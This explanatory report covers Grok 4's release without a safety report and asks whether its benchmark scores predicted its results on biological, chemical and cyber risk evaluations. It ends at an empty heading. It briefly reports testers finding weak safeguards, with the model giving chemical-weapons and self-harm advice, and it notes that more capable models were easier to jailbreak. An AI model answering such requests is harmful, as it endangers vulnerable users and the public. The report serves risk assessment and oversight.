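# What Grok 4's benchmark scores suggested about its biological and cyber risk, and what xAI's later model card reported

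## Grok 4's release without a safety report, and the tests used to judge danger

Grok 4 is a large language model from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Musk introduced it late on 9 July 2025 in a livestream that emphasized its benchmark scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Benchmarks are standard sets of problems for comparing models, and xAI presented Grok 4 as a new top scorer.

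xAI released Grok 4 to the public without a model card, a developer's public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a system card). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. Until then, anyone who wanted to know whether Grok 4 could help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network, had to rely on indirect evidence: its scores on general tests, other developers' reports on models of similar strength, and what outsiders could learn by trying requests on the product itself.

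Objections came within days of the release. A user who had been testing the model pointed out in an early forum post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, that it had no public safety card. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, dated 17 July, quoted an Anthropic safety researcher who objected to the omission. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* carried a similar complaint from an OpenAI researcher. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed or would be published. An earlier version of Grok had made headlines the same week for antisemitic posts, a separate issue from help with weapons or hacking.

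### What a model card contains, and what xAI had promised

By mid-2025 most leading developers published a model card for their strongest models, though sometimes late. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had both released models before their cards were ready. xAI differed in July because it had given no sign that a card would follow.

A model card is the developer's own account of its model, and normally covers performance, limitations and potential dangers. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies pledged to report on every significant new public release and to include their safety evaluations, among them tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not join that pledge, but its eventual card for Grok 4 has the usual parts. xAI sorts the model's behaviour into three groups: abuse potential (whether the model complies with harmful requests, and how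 easily an attacker can hijack it), concerning propensities (such as deception and flattery) and dual-use capabilities (skills that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes). For each group, the company describes its tests, gives results and lists the measures it has taken.

xAI had signed a different pledge. On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, xAI among them, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France, and xAI put out a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025. They also undertook to assess the risks of a model before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which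 a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

Whether xAI broke this promise in July is less clear than some of the criticism implied. The Seoul text does not mention model cards or set a deadline for reporting on an individual model, so on a strict reading xAI missed no deadline by staying silent for six weeks. Companies may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, although they are then supposed to share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. But the signatories had agreed to assess risks before deployment and be open about how they did so, and a company that has finished its assessment would not seem to need another six weeks to publish a summary. The pledge had no enforcement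 mechanism. Such voluntary commitments have since weakened across the industry. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a new safety index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, in which xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

### Capability and safeguards

The danger a public model poses depends on its capabilities and on the safeguards that limit what users can get out of it. Developers can train the model to refuse, add instructions to the system prompt (standing text placed ahead of every conversation), and run filters that reject certain requests before the model answers them. A model with expert knowledge of virology may give an attacker very little if its filters work, and so may a model that answers everything but has only undergraduate textbook knowledge. The worrying case is a capable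 model with weak safeguards, and identifying it requires measuring both capabilities and safeguards.

Developers can separate what a model is able to do from what it refuses to do because they control the model. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before measuring its dual-use capabilities, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. It then restored the safeguards and measured the answer rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered when it should have refused. xAI cautions that a high score on the capability tests means a greater ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

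Grok 4's danger is harder to judge from outside xAI. If a user asks for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses, the user learns something about the safeguards but nothing about the model's knowledge of virology. If the model answers, a safeguard has failed, but it takes a trained virologist to judge whether the answer would work in a laboratory. Scores on harmless science questions don't measure refusals. Without a model card, the public had neither test results with the safeguards off nor a description of the safeguards.

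Safeguards also vary between products and over time, even when the underlying model stays the same. xAI offers Grok 4 to businesses through a programming interface (the API) and to consumers through its own apps. Only API customers can write their own system prompts, so the two groups have different ways to attack the model. The August card covers the versions available to customers at that time, so it does not establish which protections were already running on 9 July.

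A model can be good at something difficult without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether a skill does this depends on who is using the model. Fluent advice on laboratory technique may matter a great deal to a person who has equipment and materials but lacks experience, and hardly at all to someone with no laboratory.

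### Four reasoning benchmarks

The evidence available at launch came mostly from reasoning benchmarks, public tests of general problem-solving that nobody designed to measure danger.

Humanity's Last Exam has the widest range, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. One question is about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, first tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that mathematics makes up 41 per cent of the final set, biology and medicine 11 per cent and chemistry 7 per cent. The organisers barred any content related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam leaves out the knowledge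 that matters most for judging this kind of risk. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Humanity's Last Exam* that expert reviewers disagreed with about 15 per cent of the official answers, and with roughly 18 per cent in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, so a gap of a few points between two models on the biology questions would mean little.

GPQA Diamond is closer to laboratory science. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The Diamond portion is the 198 hardest. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the designers kept only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

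ARC-AGI-2 requires no specialist knowledge, or even language. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tried candidate puzzles on 407 people and found no clear link between success and a person's occupation or technical background. They treat scores below 5 per cent as noise, and in May 2025 the best systems they listed had reached only 3 per cent. A strong result would suggest that a model can cope with unfamiliar problems, but it would be weak evidence about the model's biological or cyber risk.

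FrontierMath is an advanced mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Its problems range from undergraduate level to research that would occupy a professional. Even abstract questions must have a single exact number as the answer, which makes large-scale testing practical, as one of the problem writers explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). According to a company blog, Digital Applied (2026), an Epoch AI audit found errors in 42 per cent of the original problems, and a corrected set came out in June 2026. Nobody had reported this flaw in July 2025. If the figure is right, FrontierMath scores from 2025 are less reliable than they looked.

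### Four dangerous capability evaluations

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. xAI used four of them for the biology, chemistry and cyber results in its model card.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Its cyber questions follow the stages of an attack on a computer system and include finding vulnerabilities and working out what a simple compiled program does. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower and more practical, with questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory work on viruses. Some questions include images, but xAI used only the text ones. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can spot mistakes in written laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment.

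Unlike these three, CyBench requires the model to act. It has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model can use tools and run code, and it works without guidance. Most of what CyBench and the WMDP cyber questions measure is also useful to defenders, and xAI concedes that purely offensive topics are much harder to isolate in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry.

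Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety, advises xAI and co-authored Humanity's Last Exam, WMDP and VCT, three of the tests discussed here. This connection is no reason to think the scores are wrong.

| Test | Form of the task | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short exact answers (76%) or a choice of five or more options (24%) | Share correct, with an AI model as marker | None |
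| GPQA Diamond | Choice of four options | Share correct; guessing yields 25% | On all 448 GPQA questions: experts 65%, skilled non-experts with web access 34% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Completing a grid | Share of puzzles solved | At least two non-experts solved every puzzle; 75% of attempts succeeded, averaged by puzzle |
| FrontierMath | One exact answer | Share of problems solved | On 23 problems: average team below 22%, all eight teams combined above 22% |
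| WMDP | Knowledge questions | Share correct | None in xAI's card |
| VCT | Virology troubleshooting questions | Share correct | Experts 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in protocols | Share correct | Experts 38.4% |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges with tools | Share solved without guidance | None in xAI's card |

The human figures come from very different people tested under very different conditions. Those tested on ARC-AGI-2 were paid members of the public. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a test of about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, who worked in teams of four or five with internet access and had four and a half hours. The 22 per cent in the table is the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which beat the average team but not the teams' combined result.

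The expert figure for GPQA needs particular caution because it is for the full set, from which the Diamond questions were selected. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from a public library of ready-made AI tests, lists 69.7 per cent as the expert baseline beside its Diamond results and 65 per cent elsewhere, without explaining the difference. The VCT comparison is also unclear, because xAI compares Grok 4's score on the text questions with an expert score of 22.1 per cent but does not state whether the experts answered only those questions or the whole test, including images. xAI gives no human figure for WMDP or CyBench, so readers of the card can compare Grok 4's results on those two only with other models' scores.

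## What observers concluded from Grok 4's launch scores

Fortune (2025) reported that Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 could outdo nearly every graduate student in every discipline at once. Read literally, that would include graduate students in virology and computer security. The scores xAI showed covered a much narrower range of subjects, and some depended heavily on how the company had run the test.

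### The scores and their settings

The results on Humanity's Last Exam varied most with the setting. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race Heats Up* (2025), xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4 per cent without tools and 38.6 per cent with tools such as web search and code execution. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on a problem in parallel and compares their answers, reached 44.4 per cent. The best rivals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had scored 26.9 and 24.9 per cent with tools. Grok 4 was therefore about level with these rivals even without tools, and its score with tools was almost 12 points above Gemini's.

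Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured 24 per cent on the same exam. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted this with the 44 per cent from the launch. Most of the gap probably comes from the tools and the parallel copies, because xAI itself reported a score close to 24 per cent for the model without tools. Web search also changes what the exam measures, since a model that can look things up is tested on finding information as well as on knowing it.

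The ARC-AGI-2 result has better support. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American that the foundation had run Grok 4 on puzzles xAI could not see and confirmed xAI's results. Grok 4 scored 15.9 per cent, nearly double the next best score. This was above both the noise threshold in the test designers' paper and the stricter threshold of 10 per cent used in a comment on the result at the time.

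In *Grok 4*, a blog post from the day after the release, Willison (2025) cited Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines a range of tests. He could not tell whether the scores in xAI's presentation belonged to Grok 4 or to Grok 4 Heavy. Grok 4 cost $30 a month and Heavy cost $300, so which model earned the scores affects how many people could use a model as strong as the one in the charts.

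| Test | Setting | Grok 4 | Best rival | Who tested Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | No tools | 25.4% | Not given | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Independent run | 24% | Lower than Grok 4 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | With tools | 38.6% | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4% | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| GPQA | Version unclear | 88.9% | 86.4% | xAI |
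| ARC-AGI-2 | Hidden puzzles | 15.9% | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4) | xAI; ARC Prize Foundation |
| FrontierMath | Includes the hardest tier | 12–14% | 19% (o4-mini) | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | Combined score | 73 | 70 (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |

Some of these leads are small. If the GPQA figures refer to the 198 Diamond questions, Grok 4 beat the runner-up by five questions, which could be due to chance. Grok 4 was behind on FrontierMath. In July, it was reasonable to conclude that xAI had caught up with the leading developers and was ahead of them on some tests.

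The launch benchmarks covered very little biology. Humanity's Last Exam has few biology questions and none related to weapons of mass destruction. Most of the other launch results came from mathematics contests, including a perfect score on a 2025 American competition for secondary school students. The closest evidence on hacking was LiveCodeBench, which tests writing correct programs rather than breaking into them. xAI reported a score of 79.4 per cent on it, against 75.8 for the next best model.

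### The argument from rival models

Since the launch scores did not measure dangerous capabilities, the best route to an estimate went through models whose developers had measured them. The argument has four steps:

1. Grok 4 does about as well as the strongest rival models on general tests.
2. Models that do about equally well on general tests have roughly similar dangerous capabilities.
3. The developers of the rival models have tested for dangerous capabilities, and say that their models may be near or past a capability threshold for biological weapons.
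4. Therefore Grok 4 is probably near or past such a threshold too.

The strength of this argument depended on the date. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists the declarations by company. Anthropic made the first in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before Grok 4 came out. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, in the week after Grok 4's launch, and Google DeepMind in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI made its declaration about Grok 4 in August too. An observer could point to one other company on launch day and three a few weeks later, which made it much easier to argue that the newest models in general were reaching this level.

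However, the declarations were mostly about models other than those in the benchmark comparisons. Observers compared Grok 4 with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and only Anthropic had said that its model might be dangerous. Stein-Perlman notes that the developers of o3-pro (a version of o3 that uses more computing power on each answer) and Gemini 2.5 Pro said those models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Judging only by the companies' statements, an observer on 9 July would have found more support for the view that a model as strong as Grok 4 was below the threshold.

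This is odder still given the index scores, because Claude Opus 4, the only model with a declaration, scored lowest of the five in Willison's list. It scored 64, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 68 and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70. One could conclude that if a score of 64 is enough to cause concern, then Grok 4's 73 certainly is, or that the index is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

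A third explanation is that the companies differed more than their models did. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the threshold for Anthropic's stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Stein-Perlman had also argued that the companies' test reports did not support their assurances about the earlier models. If they were right, Anthropic was just the first to admit a problem its competitors shared, and the argument about Grok 4 regains most of its strength. But it then rests on outside researchers' judgement of those reports instead of the developers' own conclusions.

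A company may declare a model high-risk only as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Agent, while saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. On one set of ten very hard biology questions, Agent averaged four correct answers and o3 averaged 1.5, but the two did about equally well on several other tests. Experts who examined Agent thought it could help users considerably, particularly those who already had laboratory experience. Declarations like this one can support the argument that xAI had no good grounds for assuming Grok 4 was harmless, but they can't show that Grok 4 would get a novice through making a weapon.

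ChatGPT Agent is also more than a language model, since OpenAI built it by combining a feature that operates a computer with one that carries out long research tasks online. Grok 4 could search the web and run code too, but similar scores on a written exam would not show that the two products were equally good at finding and combining information over many steps.

The argument supported no conclusion about cyber risk, because none of the four companies was saying that its model had crossed a threshold for hacking. Their declarations all concerned biology, in some cases together with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

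*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that even AI companies find it very difficult to evaluate a competitor's model accurately, or to be confident that its safeguards are weaker than their own. Some companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, so a company that overestimated Grok 4's capabilities might relax its own without good reason.

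### What each observer claimed

The people who commented on Grok 4 in July made parts of the argument above, but none set out all of it. Several of their best-known remarks were about something else.

Eleventh Hour, the forum user who had complained early on about the missing safety card, linked the benchmarks to danger most directly. The user argued that the abilities behind Grok 4's scores, such as reasoning and technical knowledge, were just as available for harmful requests, which the model had readily answered in the user's own tests. The user also wrote that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from helping with advanced biological weapons work at a high level of skill.

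That last claim went beyond the evidence. Eleventh Hour said the trials had not covered advanced biological weapons capabilities or malicious code, and did not report checking whether any of the model's instructions would work. The tester had first-hand evidence that the safeguards were weak, but for the idea that Grok 4 could offer expert guidance, the post relied on xAI's own publicity, namely Musk's line about PhD-level ability in every field. In the discussion that followed, Eleventh Hour took the milder position that the model did not yet threaten human survival, and that the most serious finding was how easily a vulnerable person could get instructions for self-harm.

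Stein-Perlman's criticism in July was mainly about xAI's conduct. He accepted that Grok 4 was plausibly the most capable model available, but wrote that he was not worried about the risk from current models. He objected because a company that stays silent about the safety of its best model may also fail to notice, or to admit, warning signs in a more dangerous one. In the same discussion he said that other developers were probably wrong to deny that their models gave substantial help with biological misuse. This is compatible with his lack of worry, because he has explained elsewhere that he considers misuse through a company's own service a fairly small part of the total risk from AI. His views imply that Grok 4 probably could give substantial help, but that this was not the main reason to criticise xAI.

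One commenter under his post went further and said that equally capable models from different companies are almost equally dangerous. The commenter was thinking of the danger that future systems might take power away from humanity, so the claim is not the second step of the argument from rival models, though it resembles it out of context. The commenter also suggested, partly in jest, that all models are safe until they clearly surpass the best humans. On that view, safeguards against misuse and tests for help with bioterrorism hardly matter. Someone worried about a person using Grok 4 to make a weapon can't accept the claim in this form, because two equally knowledgeable models pose very different risks if one refuses to help and the other does not. The narrower point that equal general ability probably means roughly equal dangerous knowledge still applies to misuse.

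The two critics from rival companies did not estimate Grok 4's capabilities. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher whom Nolan quoted, asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would call for additional safeguards. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, complained that there was "no information about any safety or dangerous capability evals", in a thread that Mowshowitz (2025) reproduced in *AI #125*. Barak also thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, and pointed out that the model gave advice on chemical weapons, which is an observation about its safeguards. He worried more broadly that companies that don't practise testing and monitoring now will be badly prepared when the risks are greater.

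Both men worked for competitors, and Barak said that this had made him reluctant to post. But their complaint that xAI had published nothing is easy to check. It is also compatible with the argument from rival models, because a person can think that Grok 4 is probably about as dangerous as Claude Opus 4 and still say that nobody outside xAI knows. OpenAI had decided that such uncertainty was enough reason to add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. By the same standard, xAI needed either test results that ruled out the danger or strong protections from launch.

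No one in this group predicted Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, CyBench or any other dangerous capability evaluation. People did bet on its general scores. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance at 1 per cent that Grok 4 would enter the public leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam at 45 per cent or higher within a month of its release. This was not a bold forecast, since xAI had claimed only 44.4 per cent. Because no one predicted numbers for biology or hacking, the later model card could not clearly prove anyone wrong, as "probably near or past a threshold" is compatible with a wide range of scores.

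### Whether xAI had tested the model at all

Some observers also concluded from the missing report that xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman wrote in July that, as far as he understood, the company had run no such evaluations. Marks came close to saying the same. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, quotes him as saying that Google and OpenAI at least do something to assess safety before deployment and document what they find, but that xAI does not.

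Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, called this false. He said the company had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he did not name them or give results.

Hendrycks was in a much better position than his critics to know whether xAI had tested Grok 4, although as an adviser he also had a reason to defend the company. The critics inferred a lack of testing from a lack of publication, which is generally a weak inference. Marks himself accepted that Google and OpenAI had done their tests even when their model cards came late. The inference was somewhat stronger for xAI, because the company had no record of publishing such results for earlier models and had missed the three-month deadline it set in February for updating its draft risk policy.

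The card did not settle the dispute, because it does not include the dates of the tests. It shows only that xAI had results by 20 August. xAI may have run the tests before the release, as the Seoul commitments required, or it may have run some or all of them in the following weeks, when the criticism peaked. Hendrycks's statement, made within about a week of the launch, is the best evidence that at least some testing came early.

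The denial was also narrower than it may have seemed at the time, because Hendrycks spoke of capability evaluations and Eleventh Hour had complained about safeguards. Both could have been right, since xAI could have carefully measured the model's knowledge of virology and still released it with poor safeguards.

### Better on tests than in use

The main objection to the argument from rival models was that Grok 4's scores made it look better than it was. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about model training, found it impressive but called it "benchmaxxed", meaning that xAI had optimised it for benchmarks at the expense of ordinary usefulness. Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict in a long review. He thought that xAI's staff had been under strong pressure to produce record scores, though not that the company had cheated, exactly.

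His explanation was xAI's unusually heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method works best where a computer can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and much of programming, and benchmark questions are also easiest to write in those subjects. A company that pushed this kind of training very far would get a model that excels at exam questions without improving as much on vague or messy tasks, even if the model had never seen a question from the real tests.

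There was a fair amount of evidence for this. When the company Yupp let people try Grok 4 on about 6,000 requests of their own, the model ranked 66th, behind its predecessor Grok 3. Yupp blamed slow responses, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the much slower GPT-4.5 had the highest rating. The economist Alex Tabarrok concluded after about an hour of use that xAI had fitted the model too closely to its tests. In *AI #125*, Mowshowitz reports that he found Grok 4's analysis of a research paper much worse than those by Claude Opus and o3-pro. Epoch AI's FrontierMath result was further evidence, since Grok 4 scored below o4-mini on problems that call for longer reasoning than most exam questions do.

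Other evidence went against it. Grok 4 ranked first on Deep Research Bench, a test of finding and checking information online. The forecaster Peter Wildeford tried the model and thought it was, on average, neither better nor worse than Claude 4 or o3. Memorised answers cannot explain the ARC-AGI-2 score, because xAI had no access to the puzzles in the foundation's own test, but practice on similar puzzles might explain part of it. Outsiders could not check whether it did. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that xAI had disclosed neither its training methods nor its training data.

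Even Mowshowitz placed Grok 4 in the same range as Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the areas where it was strong. If those areas include the ones relevant to weapons, his comparison is enough to support the argument from rival models.

Grok 4's launch scores may well have reflected useful knowledge of biology and chemistry. Users who disliked its writing often praised its knowledge. One found that it could answer questions about obscure recent thermodynamics experiments that every other model had failed to answer, and Eleventh Hour agreed that its knowledge was very strong. Awkward prose and poor conversation would do little to make a correct answer less useful to someone who wanted help with a pathogen. But a model that knows many facts can't necessarily solve unfamiliar problems. The engineer Casey Handmer asked Grok 4 three difficult physics questions and got low-quality answers, though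 they were slightly better than those of its competitors. The best one, about a nuclear reactor for Mars, drew on a post from Handmer's own blog. A model that works this way can save an attacker a lot of searching, but it will be less useful once an experiment fails for a reason that nobody has written about.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on how dangerous Grok 4 would be in practice than on how well it would score on tests of dangerous capabilities. Most of these tests are written exams, and even the practical questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about laboratory problems that the question writers have already described and solved. If xAI had made Grok 4 unusually good at exam questions, it should do well on these too, but a high score would be weaker evidence of its value in a real laboratory than the same score from a model with a more even record. Someone who agreed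 with Lambert and Mowshowitz therefore had reason to be careful in interpreting high biology scores from xAI, but no reason to expect low ones.

Hacking is different because a model working through CyBench has to recover from its own mistakes. Some users preferred Grok 4 to o3-pro for difficult Python problems, while others said it made simple errors that Claude or Gemini would not have made. It came fourth on Aider's programming benchmark, behind two versions of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The complaints were a reason to expect Grok 4 to do worse on CyBench than its written exam scores suggested.

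## Do general scores predict scores on dangerous capability evaluations?

The argument from rival models relies on the assumption that two models with similar general scores can also answer questions about viruses, chemical weapons and hacking similarly well. Researchers tested a version of this assumption on written exams a year before Grok 4 came out, and it held up well. There is less evidence that it holds for hacking challenges that a model has to work through step by step.

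### Weapons knowledge and general ability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score.

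Next they compared this general ranking of the models with the ranking on WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 for WMDP's biology questions, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The published WMDP figures are negative because the researchers reversed the scores so that a higher score meant a safer model. For GPQA the correlation was 0.78, so in this group a general score predicted knowledge of dangerous biology slightly better than it predicted answers to graduate-level science questions.

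The same researchers also measured how well the models resisted three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlations between resistance and general capability lay between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to jailbreak. Grok 4's exam results alone could therefore support a reasonable guess about its knowledge, but not about how often it would answer harmful requests.

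Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, co-wrote the paper, which showed a year before Grok 4's launch that a model with record general scores would probably also score high on WMDP.

The correlations are high partly because the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and nearly any test will rank a tiny model below a huge one. In July 2025 the useful comparison was between Grok 4 and a handful of other top models. Their general scores were close together, so small differences in special strengths can easily change their order on dangerous capability evaluations.

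### One scale for many benchmarks

Later studies cover far more models, though mostly on ordinary benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula is short:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability grows. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A much stronger model should score close to 100, and a much weaker one close to 0. A computer adjusts C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

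We can use such a curve to predict a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken. We estimate the model's capability from the tests it did take, and the new benchmark's difficulty and slope from other models' results on it. Epoch AI, where several of these researchers work, publishes fitted curves of this kind for its own regularly updated capability index. The gap between the predicted and actual scores is the residual, which contains everything a single number leaves out: unusual strengths in particular areas, differences in how people ran the test, and luck.

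Ho and colleagues' predictions explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a similar curve to data from 782 models and estimates the remaining error. For a predicted score of 50 per cent, one standard deviation either side covers roughly 39 to 61 per cent, so an error of ten points on a single benchmark is common.

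Some of the errors follow a pattern. For example, Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on a test of image understanding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main component of a large set of scores captures only about half of the variation. A second, weaker component separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those good at advanced mathematics and vision, with Claude models at one end. Grok 4's best launch results were in mathematics contests, so a hacking score predicted from them could well be too high.

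*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found that a single number doesn't fully summarize a model's benchmark scores. Across 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. The study then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one in the best-fitting method, but one factor did better with a different family of statistical methods, so the extra factors are probably real but small.

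Release dates inflate these figures. About half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor is associated with release date, since newer models are usually better at everything. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories such as mathematics and coding, and warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more strongly than benchmarks covering recent ones. The correlations should therefore be weaker among Grok 4 and its rivals, which all came out at about the same time.

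Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness offers two explanations for why general scores would predict knowledge of virology. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work on every skill that customers want, so that unrelated skills rise together. Few customers ask for help with weapons, so if the second explanation were the only one, scores on dangerous topics should lag behind. In Ren and colleagues' data they did not, but that may only mean that a model trained on much of the internet learns hazardous biology along with everything else.

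In a short talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, said that trends on tests in other fields seem to line up with those in biology. He gave no correlation, but he works with far more biology results than most people have seen.

### Why hacking is harder to predict

A written question about computer security is much like any other exam question, but a CyBench challenge requires many actions in a row, so small differences in reliability add up. Suppose a challenge takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish 60 per cent of such challenges, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish 35 per cent. Real challenges are less strict, because the model can notice an error and try something else, but exams with one answer per question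 hardly measure that skill.

CyBench is also small, with 40 challenges. If a model can solve half of all challenges of this type, its score on a random set of 40 will typically be off by about 8 percentage points by chance. For a test with 322 questions, like the full VCT, the typical error is about 3 points.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and got about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The best public system using the same model reached 62 per cent, and no single general score for the model could have predicted both results.

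Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast scores on CyBench. They ran 17 models on it with their simple tools and fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from its Elo rating, which comes from users' votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. By extending the trend in Elo ratings, they forecast that the best models would solve 55 per cent of CyBench in January 2026, or 66 per cent with better tools. That is not a forecast for any particular model in July 2025.

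They checked the accuracy of their method on six written benchmarks with 38 older models, not on CyBench. The typical error was about 7 points when they predicted a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others, 8 points when they used Elo ratings, and 15 when they used only the release date. Most of these models also predate the kind that reasons at length before answering, as Grok 4 does, so the curve may predict too low a score for Grok 4. Elo would also have been an awkward basis for predicting Grok 4's scores, because Grok 4 did poorly when people compared models on their own requests.

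General scores can still predict how well models do on multi-step work overall. Ho and colleagues compared their combined capability score with the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. The score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75 per cent for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), a large collection of results on agent tasks, ranks 74 models much as Epoch AI's general index does, with a correlation of 0.84. But a score that predicts results well across thousands of tasks could still be far off on a set of 40 hacking challenges.

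### Predicting Grok 4's virology score

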